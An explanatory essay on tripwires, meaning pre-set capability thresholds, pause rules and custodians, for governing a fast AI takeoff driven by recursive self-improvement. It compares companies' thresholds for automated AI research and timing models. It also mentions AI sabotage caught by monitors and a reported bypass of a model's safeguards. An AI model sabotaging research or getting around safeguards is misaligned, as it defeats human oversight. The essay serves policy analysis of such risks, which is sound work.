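# Tripwires for a Fast AI Takeoff: Whether Rules Set in Advance Can Govern It

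## What are a fast takeoff and a tripwire?

A fast takeoff is a hypothetical period of weeks or months in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. In AI governance, a tripwire is a condition set in advance that, when met, requires a response also set in advance. AI companies have published tripwires since 2023, mostly as promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". Tripwires could matter in a fast takeoff because a legislature that starts work after the takeoff begins may not pass a law before it ends, whereas a rule already in force could apply from the first day.

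### How a takeoff could happen

Most accounts of a fast takeoff depend on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. People use the phrase loosely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research, which already happens every day at the leading companies. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves the phrase for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. This stronger kind is *full* recursive self-improvement, which, according to Anthropic, nobody had achieved when the essay appeared.

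Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, described how a fast takeoff could happen. He estimated that the top AI research teams each had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers. If a model could do their work, running many copies of it at once might amount to hiring hundreds of thousands more. The copies would find better ways to train models, and copies of the next model would find further improvements.

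Whether each round of that loop is shorter than the last depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first round of improvement takes six months and doubles the speed of research. If the second doubling needs the same amount of research as the first, it takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and in theory an endless series of doublings fits into a year. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the one before, every round takes six months.

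A software-only takeoff is a fast takeoff driven by better algorithms and training methods, without more computer chips. Researchers often combine software and hardware gains in one measure, effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. By this measure, making training methods ten times as efficient is equivalent to using ten times as many chips.

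Anthropic runs a small-scale example of this with each new model. Its staff give Claude some code that trains a small AI system and ask for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026, entirely by rewriting the code. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training runs.

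Outsiders might therefore not notice a takeoff driven by better training methods. A takeoff that needed more chips would leave traces well ahead of time, in factory orders, building sites and grid connections. A better training method is a change to some files, and it runs on machines the company already owns and keeps busy, so power use would stay about the same. The company also wouldn't have to release the resulting model, since its most valuable use might be inside the company, on the next round of research. Only a handful of firms have the chips and models to attempt this, so very few people might know. In discussing arms control, Anthropic similarly argues that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that their ingredients have many ordinary uses.

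None of this establishes that a takeoff will come. Experiments use up computing power, and a shortage of chips or electricity could hold the loop back however many copies of the AI are running. Speeding up one part of a process also tends to move the delay elsewhere, and Anthropic has already found human review of code becoming a bottleneck as Claude writes more of it. But forecasts of full recursive self-improvement have moved closer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2026 that there was a more than 60 percent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. By November, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, were reporting that some people expected this by the following summer. A fast takeoff would also require the successors to arrive quickly and each to be a large step up.

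### The six parts of a tripwire

A tripwire needs more than a line that a model might cross. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked companies to specify limits, protections, evaluations and responses. It also asked for accountability, including some assurance that nobody changes the rules hastily or secretly. Anthropic's 2026 essay adds that a credible pause must specify who adjudicates and what lifts it. Together, these requirements give a tripwire six parts. The table shows each part for an invented company, Larkfield, that worries about a takeoff starting in its own offices.

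| Part | What it settles | Larkfield's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | What has to become true | A model can finish, alone, research projects that take an experienced Larkfield researcher a month |
| Test | How anyone would know | Forty such projects, kept out of the training data. Staff run them every four weeks, and also whenever effective compute has doubled. Twenty completed projects count as a crossing |
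| Response | What happens then | Within a day, Larkfield stops training more capable models and takes the model off AI research. Existing products stay on sale |
| Custodian | Who declares the crossing and orders the response | A panel of three outsiders whom the chief executive cannot dismiss and who get the results when the staff do |
| Rule for amendment | How the tripwire itself may change | The panel must agree, and Larkfield must publish the change ninety days ahead. No change can take effect during a halt |
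| Condition for resuming | What ends the response | Hired attackers spend a month failing to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Larkfield's monitors catch 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage |

In March, Larkfield's newest model completes eleven of the forty projects, and work continues. In May, a new training method doubles effective compute without any new chips, so the staff have to run the test early. The model completes twenty-three projects. The head of research objects that four of them resemble published papers, which the model may have memorized. Without those four, the score is nineteen, one short of triggering the tripwire.

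The rule does not cover this case, so it matters who decides. The panel declares a crossing, orders the halt and asks for four fresh projects. Larkfield's managers then propose raising the threshold to thirty, arguing that the model still needs people to choose its projects. They may be right, but the amendment rule requires them to wait until the halt is over. The hired attackers gain access to the model's weights in nine days. Larkfield spends the summer on security and passes both checks in September, and the panel lets training restart.

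Without the panel, the head of research would decide whether a result of twenty-three really means nineteen. If there were no amendment rule, the company could raise the threshold to thirty the same day. A halt with no condition for resuming either lasts forever or ends when somebody loses patience, which gives everyone at the company a reason to avoid declaring one.

Setting the bar at twenty instead of forty leaves a margin for error, as real rules do. The margin is needed because models improve between tests, and testers can miss abilities that better prompting would have brought out. Anthropic's first policy called for testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute. It aimed to set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that a model could not cross the whole gap between tests.

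### Three families

The most common tripwires are capability thresholds, which are set levels of AI ability. If a model reaches one, the company must put specified safeguards in place, and work can continue if they are ready in time. Karnofsky gave an example in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Suppose a model could advise a novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer could then deploy the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights.

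A pause commitment requires a blunter response, halting training or deployment until safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's original promise to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. Anthropic has since changed that promise. The two families overlap, because a threshold that requires safeguards nobody knows how to build is in practice a pause. METR gave an example in 2023, when it suggested that a policy might commit a company to an indefinite pause if AI became able to automate AI research.

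Companies can nonetheless adopt capability thresholds without conditions for halting development, or the reverse. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' documents and found thresholds in nine and halting conditions in eight. Amazon and xAI had thresholds but no halting conditions, while NVIDIA had halting conditions but no thresholds.

Charter clauses triggered by a rival's progress are much rarer. The best-known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, where the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it does. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This condition would be met in another developer's laboratory, where OpenAI cannot run the test.

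A rival's progress can also release a company from its promises. Karnofsky's primer suggested that early voluntary commitments might contain an "escape clause" that applies if a developer outside the rules is close to building more capable models.

### Where the idea came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the general scheme in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy", and credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the thinking. Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and METR's *Published company policies* lists versions up to 3.4. The original, Anthropic (2023), covered only catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier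 Safety Framework in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce similar documents, which are generally called frontier safety frameworks.

Karnofsky, who had helped METR with the early work, defined the underlying form, the if-then commitment, in general terms in his September 2024 primer. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to implement them. Karnofsky credits the term to an earlier paper.

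He favors the form mainly because it lets people who disagree about the danger agree on a rule without first settling their disagreement. Someone who thinks a model could soon help a novice build a weapon expects the commitment to force serious safeguards soon, while someone who thinks this will never happen expects it to require little more than some testing. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, defended the approach on similar grounds, arguing that restrictions begin only when there is evidence for them, and that the evidence is a capability found in testing, so nobody has to wait for a disaster.

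The agreement is limited, since the same two people still have to settle where the line goes and which test counts. Karnofsky conceded that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and that the approach may never be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. He also thought voluntary promises would not be enough in the long run, and hoped companies' experience with them would teach regulators what works.

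The December 2024 paper turned to where the lines should go. Karnofsky wanted each tripwire to rest on a plausible threat with very high potential damage, roughly a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon. The safeguards should also be hard to build, because if a fix is quick and cheap a company can simply apply it, with no need to commit itself years ahead. He proposed six candidates:

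- advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a moderately resourced state develop far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper for each person persuaded
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities
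- automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it

Only the last of these bears on a fast takeoff. Karnofsky gave it a wide scope because rapid progress in AI could bring on the other dangers before anyone had prepared for them.

Karnofsky also wanted each tripwire to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. For the first candidate, that might mean having the model walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Most tests in use were far easier. It is reassuring when a model fails an easy test, but passing one is little evidence of the dangerous ability, so developers would need a harder test once models began to pass. A model that passed even the limit eval might still lack the ability, but no practical test would remain to show this, and he thought developers should then act as though the model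 had it.

He called the list a sketch, and the threat analysis behind it was informal. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

The twelve companies with published frameworks in METR's December 2025 count were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, found no such framework at the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

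## Why might only rules made in advance be able to act?

The case for settling the rules before a takeoff starts has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A fast takeoff may be over before a legislature that starts work after it begins can pass a law.
2. The evidence that a takeoff has begun will sit inside the company where it is happening.
3. The temptation to continue will be greatest at the moment when a model reaches the threshold.
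4. Therefore only decisions that people have already taken can bind anyone during a takeoff.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI makes years' worth of its own progress in months or less, would outpace normal policymaking. The paper's co-authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue that governments would have to prepare beforehand and put the preparations into effect as evidence came in.

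Getting the evidence is also a problem. Chan and colleagues note that current reporting laws either don't address companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report about it. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimate that companies use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. If a takeoff lasted three months, outsiders who had to wait for a release might not see any evidence until it was over.

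The temptation to continue is strongest when a model crosses a threshold for AI research, because the model has just become very useful for that research and its developer would give up the most by stopping. Anthropic adds that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. The same temptation gives a company a reason to rewrite its own rule, so this is a better argument for rules that somebody else enforces than for company pledges.

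### The timing condition

The argument about speed comes down to one inequality. Governance works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out < time left

The time left to respond runs from the day a model first has the dangerous ability to the last day the response would still help.

A tripwire shortens only the middle term, the time spent deciding. People argue beforehand about whether twenty completed projects should stop a company, so they don't have to argue about it during the takeoff. Setting that threshold doesn't make test results arrive sooner, or make a training run easier to shut down or a shutdown easier to confirm. A rule can require frequent tests and rehearsals, but somebody has to build and pay for those, and a company could do so without a threshold. Deciding may also still take some time, since a custodian may have to judge whether a disputed score counts.

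California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, is an example of how long it takes to decide without a tripwire. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it about 38 weeks later, on 29 September. That was quick, but Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, exactly a year before the signing, and the two attempts together took almost twenty months. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, allows several years for Congress to act.

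The other figures in the table are invented. Detection takes six weeks, with four weeks between tests and two to run and check them. A custodian needs a week to settle disputes. Carrying out the response takes four weeks, including time to confirm that the company has stopped.

| | Detect | Decide | Carry out | Total | Twelve-month takeoff (52 weeks) | Three-month takeoff (13 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
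| New law | 6 weeks | 38 weeks | 4 weeks | 48 weeks | 4 weeks to spare | 35 weeks late |
| Tripwire | 6 weeks | 1 week | 4 weeks | 11 weeks | 41 weeks to spare | 2 weeks to spare |

A new law just fits into the twelve-month takeoff, but only if it takes effect as soon as it is signed. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, thirteen weeks after Newsom signed it, and the same delay here would bring the total to 61 weeks. The table also assumes that a response in the final week is still useful. If the response has to come by the halfway point, the deadlines are 26 weeks and six and a half weeks. A new law would then come too late in both takeoffs, and the tripwire would come too late in the shorter one. Even if the decision were instant, detecting the problem and carrying out the response would take ten weeks, so in a very short takeoff better tests and faster shutdowns matter more than a better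 threshold.

Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. At that speed, a new law would take about sixteen weeks in all, which is fast enough for a twelve-month takeoff but too slow for a three-month one. Congress had also watched the attacks on television, whereas a takeoff inside a company might produce no public event to prompt lawmakers to act.

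### How short could a software-only takeoff be?

Most estimates come from economic models of research. Tom Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, has worked on several of these models and is also a co-author of the paper by Chan and colleagues. The central quantity, the returns to research effort (*r*), is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Each doubling therefore comes sooner than the last if *r* is above 1, while progress fades if it is below 1.

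Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half after full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

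The first premise can hold even though a year and a half is about twice as long as SB 53 took to pass, because the acceleration comes late. In the simplest version of the model, with *r* and the supply of chips both constant, the pace rises in inverse proportion to the time remaining before the curve goes vertical. If the pace is ten times the original at month 18, the curve goes vertical at month 20, and by month 10 the pace has only doubled. If that doubling sets off the alarm, the delays in the table mean a governor would sign a new law just after month 20. A tripwire would have taken full effect halfway through month 13, with progress at less than three times its original pace.

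Nobody expects a real curve to go vertical, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks it is harder to come close than the standard equations suggest. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points to the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the better system it helps build. If that time is fixed, growth can be extremely fast but never goes vertical, however large each improvement is. The curve can go vertical only if the generation time shrinks toward zero.

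A frontier training run can take three months or more. If every round of improvement needed a three-month run, a three-month takeoff would have room for one round and a twelve-month takeoff for four. Companies may shorten the loop by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by training more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much time either could save.

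The most disputed limit is computing power, since experiments need chips and a software-only takeoff adds none. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the objection with a formula that economists use for combining two inputs. If the two inputs carry equal weight, it can be written as

pace = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is computing power, L is research labor, both start at 1, and ρ sets how well one can stand in for the other. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers makes the second term vanish, and the pace can never exceed 2^5, or 32 times the original. Forethought gives the ceiling as about 30. So a reader can accept that chips are a bottleneck, in this form, and still end up with a ceiling at which a year's progress takes about twelve days.

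A stricter bottleneck would sharply lower the ceiling on acceleration. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated from data how easily research labor can replace computing power. In their baseline model, labor replaces computing power easily, and a takeoff could go ahead on existing chips. Their alternative model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and there labor can hardly replace computing power. In the formula above, ρ would be very strongly negative and the ceiling would fall to about 1, which means no acceleration without more chips. Which model is right depends on whether small experiments reveal what works at large scale, and the data were too limited to settle that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise finds the bottleneck argument suggestive but the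 evidence for it shaky.

Data might also run short. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers, among others, the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. The author concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but would not stop it from accelerating.

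In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask what it would take for recursive self-improvement to speed up without any growth in staff or chips. In their model, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms has to raise the rate of further improvements by more than 1 percent. Better algorithms affect that rate directly, because old ideas make new ones easier or harder to find, and indirectly, by making AI researchers more capable. They calculate that each extra point on a common index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent, and they roughly estimate that the figure for the recent past is 9 percent and rising. They also warn that AI could improve rapidly at the narrow task of optimizing AI while improving much less at everything else, which would be a less alarming kind of takeoff.

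A government cannot determine from these models whether to plan for a software-only takeoff of three months, one of twelve months, or none at all. The first premise requires only that a short takeoff be possible, and it still is. That possibility is enough to justify a rule that imposes little burden unless somebody crosses its threshold, but it is a weaker reason for a rule that would be burdensome from the first day.

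### What cannot wait

Some preparation has to happen early even if nobody can say how fast a takeoff would be. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue this by looking beyond the pace of AI research. They expect that AI able to do research would speed up technology in general and then industry. In one version of their model, thinking makes up about 70 percent of the input to research, and physical work and equipment make up the rest. They base this split on labor's share of American research spending. Societies would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, for example about new weapons or AI that helps a small group seize power.

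MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is sensible to leave some of these problems until far better AI advisers are available. But a problem may arise before the AI that could help with it, and the chance to deal with it may be gone by the time the advice is good. Agreements and institutions also take time to build, and Chan and colleagues say that legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up.

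The argument for acting in advance supports a lot of early work, but very little of that work consists of setting tripwires. A government can train inspectors, build secure test sites and pass a law giving an official emergency powers, all without deciding what would make that official act. The argument tends to blur the difference between having a power ready and having decided when to use it.

### The order of June 2026

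In June 2026 the US government used an existing power to take two AI models off the market. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

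Commerce had no AI statute to use. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says it probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it impose a license requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation, by sending an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors bound for China, but never for anything this broad. Officials had not previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

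They reversed course almost as fast. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* reports that on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that by 1 July, Fable 5 was back on public sale worldwide, while Anthropic was still widening access to Mythos 5.

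If "rules made in advance" means fixed conditions with fixed responses, this episode refutes the claim that only such rules can act. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* pointed out that the decision rested on no formal testing and no agreed threshold. Officials saw something that worried them, used their judgment and got what they wanted the same evening. Of the six parts of a tripwire, the order had a custodian and a response but lacked a condition, a test, a rule for amendment and a published condition for resuming.

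But it also supports a weaker claim, that the authority to act has to exist in advance. Congress had passed the 2018 act, and Commerce had staff and a procedure, before anybody needed them for AI. Even that authority was in some doubt. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal theory plausible but thought it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an "export". In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to that kind of access. An essay for the Harvard Law Review was more skeptical, partly because in 2025 Commerce had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on its control list. Anthropic obeyed before anyone had resolved these questions, so a doubtful power can work quickly if the company chooses to comply.

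The order came quickly, but it is weaker evidence about a takeoff than that speed suggests. The warning came from outside Anthropic, after Fable's release. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around the model's safeguards. A model kept for internal research would have no outside users to report such a problem. The order also targeted access, and a company in a takeoff doesn't need customers. Chatham House observed that restricting models just before release does nothing to slow development. The ban on foreign employees would have disrupted Anthropic's research, but the order, as Anthropic described it, did not require the company to stop training models or using them to build the next ones.

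Acting without a stated condition also caused problems. Sacks said the flaw could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. With no agreed test, nobody could show who was right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and since it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, some observers suspected it was retaliating. Chan and colleagues had warned of this sort of abuse, writing that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favorite.

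### The case for deciding later

A person who decides during a takeoff will know things that the people who wrote a rule beforehand could not, so none of this makes fixed rules the better choice. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this case in the essay on AI policy that he published days before the Commerce letter. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help somebody make biological weapons or cause havoc on its own. It was much less clear what form the danger would take, how to test for it or which safeguards would work. Laws written then could easily have produced pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks.

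Amodei draws on Friedrich Hayek's argument that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated economic tradeoffs. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws such as SB 53 first, so that evidence from companies could guide narrower rules later. By June 2026 he thought the evidence was available, and he wanted outsiders to test models for four specific risks, including automated AI research, and the government to have the power to block a model's deployment. He runs a company that such laws would regulate, so he had a stake in their timing and strictness, but his reasoning doesn't depend on his motives, and the problem he describes is real.

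It shows up even in his own proposal, which would require outside tests for any model above a set amount of training compute. Compute is an attractive threshold because it is easy to measure. But in a software-only takeoff, better methods get more ability out of the same chips, so a dangerous model could stay below the threshold. Officials watching at the time might notice that the threshold had stopped working, but a fixed rule would keep applying it until somebody amended the rule, and a takeoff may not leave enough time for that.

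A rule that is too strict can also do harm. It might halt useful work over a test score that turns out to mean nothing, and after a few false alarms people would be more likely to ignore a real one. A bad rule could also give false comfort if everyone took a passed test as proof of safety.

On the other hand, decisions made at the time may be better informed but still bad. Fist and Khan expect that if the danger became obvious, the public would demand action and politicians might respond with ill-considered or draconian laws. They cite a proposed ban on AI data centers as an example. They want the government to prepare now, with measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be small. If a slowdown became necessary, they would base it on thresholds set through rigorous analysis. Amodei also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects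 until it is too late to manage them easily, which is as much a reason not to wait as a reason not to act early.

The timing condition helps to show when there is time for flexible judgment. A regulator with legal powers, trained staff and access to the company's test results might reach a decision in three weeks. If detecting the problem takes six weeks and carrying out the response takes four, the total is thirteen weeks. In a twelve-month takeoff, that leaves 39 weeks to spare, so giving up two weeks for a better decision seems worthwhile. In a three-month takeoff, it leaves none. The shorter the takeoff, the stronger the case for a fixed response, but rule-makers also understand very short takeoffs least.

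One way to reduce the conflict is to fix only the first response in advance. Crossing a threshold would trigger an automatic halt of a few weeks, during which people with access to the evidence would decide what to do next. The rule would then only have to specify when to halt. An unnecessary halt would delay research by a few weeks, whereas it might be impossible to undo a mistaken decision to continue. Companies would still resist the rule, because in a close race they could lose the lead during the halt.

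A more radical objection is that the choice of trigger hardly matters. If a takeoff is fast, the useful measures are much the same whichever test triggers them, and if a slightly different threshold would change the outcome, the situation was probably already beyond saving. On this view, people who spend years refining thresholds would do better to develop the measures. Some who hold this view also doubt that any test result would persuade a government to act before an actual catastrophe.

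The policy lists give this some support. Fist and Khan want more transparency about automated research, more expertise in government, better ways to verify what companies are doing and stronger defenses against attack. Chan and colleagues want standard reports, outside auditors and emergency plans. A government could start on all of these now without choosing a threshold, and most of them would shorten the time to detect a problem or the time to carry out a decision, neither of which a tripwire changes.

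The objection is weaker for measures that are too disruptive to take before they are needed. No government would halt a leading company's research today as a precaution. If a government is ever to do so, it will need a trigger precise enough that the company cannot spend three months disputing whether it has been met. Tests can also be part of the measure itself, as when a safety standard allows training to continue only after a model passes. These measures need a trigger, even if the exact number is not essential, and the trigger has to rest on something that people inside or outside the company can measure in time.

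## Can anyone define and detect the moment when AI speeds up AI research?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a capability threshold for AI research, the kind of threshold most likely to give warning of a fast takeoff. They disagree on what would count as crossing it. Anthropic has changed its wording three times in 2026, twice because people found cases that the previous wording did not settle.

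### What counts as crossing

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The upper level was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced both with the question of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

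Readers pointed out that this could mean AI doubling either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of the people who improve them. In April, Anthropic said it meant the rate of improvement. That is much harder to double, because research also depends on chips, and a researcher who works twice as fast does not get twice as many chips.

Anthropic's own example shows how much harder it is to double the overall pace of progress than to double the pace of work on methods. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples its training compute and makes its methods three times as efficient, so that effective compute rises ninefold. Two years of normal progress in one year would then raise effective compute 81-fold. If AI doubles the pace of work on methods, they become nine times as efficient in a year. With compute still tripling, effective compute rises 27-fold, which is only one and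 a half years of normal progress. To reach 81-fold with the same supply of chips, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

Anthropic rewrote the threshold again in July, in version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. Its models can now meet the threshold in either of two ways:

- They could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
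- Anthropic could "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at double the rate it would have seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the increase, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

The second route requires the doubled rate to exceed both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models.

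The July version also addressed the case where progress stays level only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic decided that this would not count under the second route, since the two effects might go on canceling out. The decision is reasonable, but it leaves a gap. If a chip shortage were holding progress back, a company could come to rely heavily on AI researchers without crossing the threshold, and then accelerate sharply when new chips arrived. Anthropic concedes in the same document that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

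The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist. It also reaches Critical if it brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024, and the company can keep up that pace for several months.

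The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has an "uplift" level and an "autonomy" level for machine-learning research. A model reaches the uplift level if it can speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It reaches the autonomy level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost.

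The table applies these definitions to four invented situations.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every researcher has an AI assistant as good as a mid-career engineer, and progress is 1.5 times as fast | Not crossed | High | Unclear, since "substantially" has no fixed minimum |
| Progress is twice as fast, mostly because of AI | Crossed | Probably High, but not Critical on speed alone | Uplift level |
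| Progress is twice as fast because the company bought far more chips | Not crossed | Neither level | Neither level |
| AI can do all the research as cheaply as the staff, but a chip shortage keeps progress at its old pace | Crossed | Critical, if the AI counts as a superhuman research scientist | Autonomy level |

If AI research at both companies were moving at three times the old pace, Anthropic would be over its only threshold for AI research, while OpenAI could still be below its upper one. A regulator who read both companies' announcements might mistakenly conclude that only Anthropic was in a takeoff.

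The definitions also differ in how long they take to apply. OpenAI's speed criterion requires several months of sustained acceleration, so in a three-month takeoff it might not be able to confirm the acceleration until the end. Until then, it would have to rely on recognizing a superhuman research scientist, for which there is no agreed test. Anthropic avoids the delay by counting what it expects as well as what it observes, but outsiders will find a forecast harder to check than a measurement.

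### How far a model can move between tests

Even a well-defined threshold is of little use if a model can go from safely below it to far above it between one test and the next. Hence the fourfold testing interval and sixfold safety buffer in Anthropic's first policy. How long those rises in effective compute take depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the number of months it takes to grow by a factor *F* is

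months = 12 × ln F ÷ ln g

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. In a model of a software-only takeoff, the chips stay fixed, so *g* is 6. A fourfold rise then takes about 9.3 months and a sixfold rise takes 12. The table also covers faster paces.

| Pace of progress | Time for a fourfold rise | Time for a sixfold rise | Rise in three months | Rise in six months |
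|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 9.3 months | 12 months | 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Twice as fast | 4.6 months | 6 months | 2.4-fold | 6-fold |
| Ten times as fast | 0.9 months | 1.2 months | 88-fold | 7,776-fold |

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report, its main public account of how dangerous its models are, every three to six months. At the ordinary pace of progress, a sixfold buffer in effective compute would easily outlast the longest gap between reports. At twice that pace, the buffer would run out in six months. At ten times the pace, it would run out in about five weeks, and effective compute would grow 88-fold between reports even if they came out every three months.

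Each report can also be up to 30 days out of date when it appears. Anthropic promises an extra analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed in public. At ten times the pace, effective compute would rise more than fourfold in those 30 days.

These deadlines govern what the public sees, and Anthropic's staff can test a model whenever they like. But the old rule had one clear advantage in a takeoff. It tied testing to growth in effective compute, so tests would automatically have become more frequent as progress sped up. Under a rule based on months, the interval stays the same however fast models improve.

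At ten times the pace, a fourfold rise takes about four weeks, which leaves little time to run the tests. Anthropic struggled with a slower schedule in 2024, when its policy also called for testing after every three months of improvements made to a model after its main training. It said this forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing, and it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic also disclosed that its latest tests had been three days late, and that the tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods could not predict with confidence how much more scaling would take a model over the threshold, so staff relied on rough predictions.

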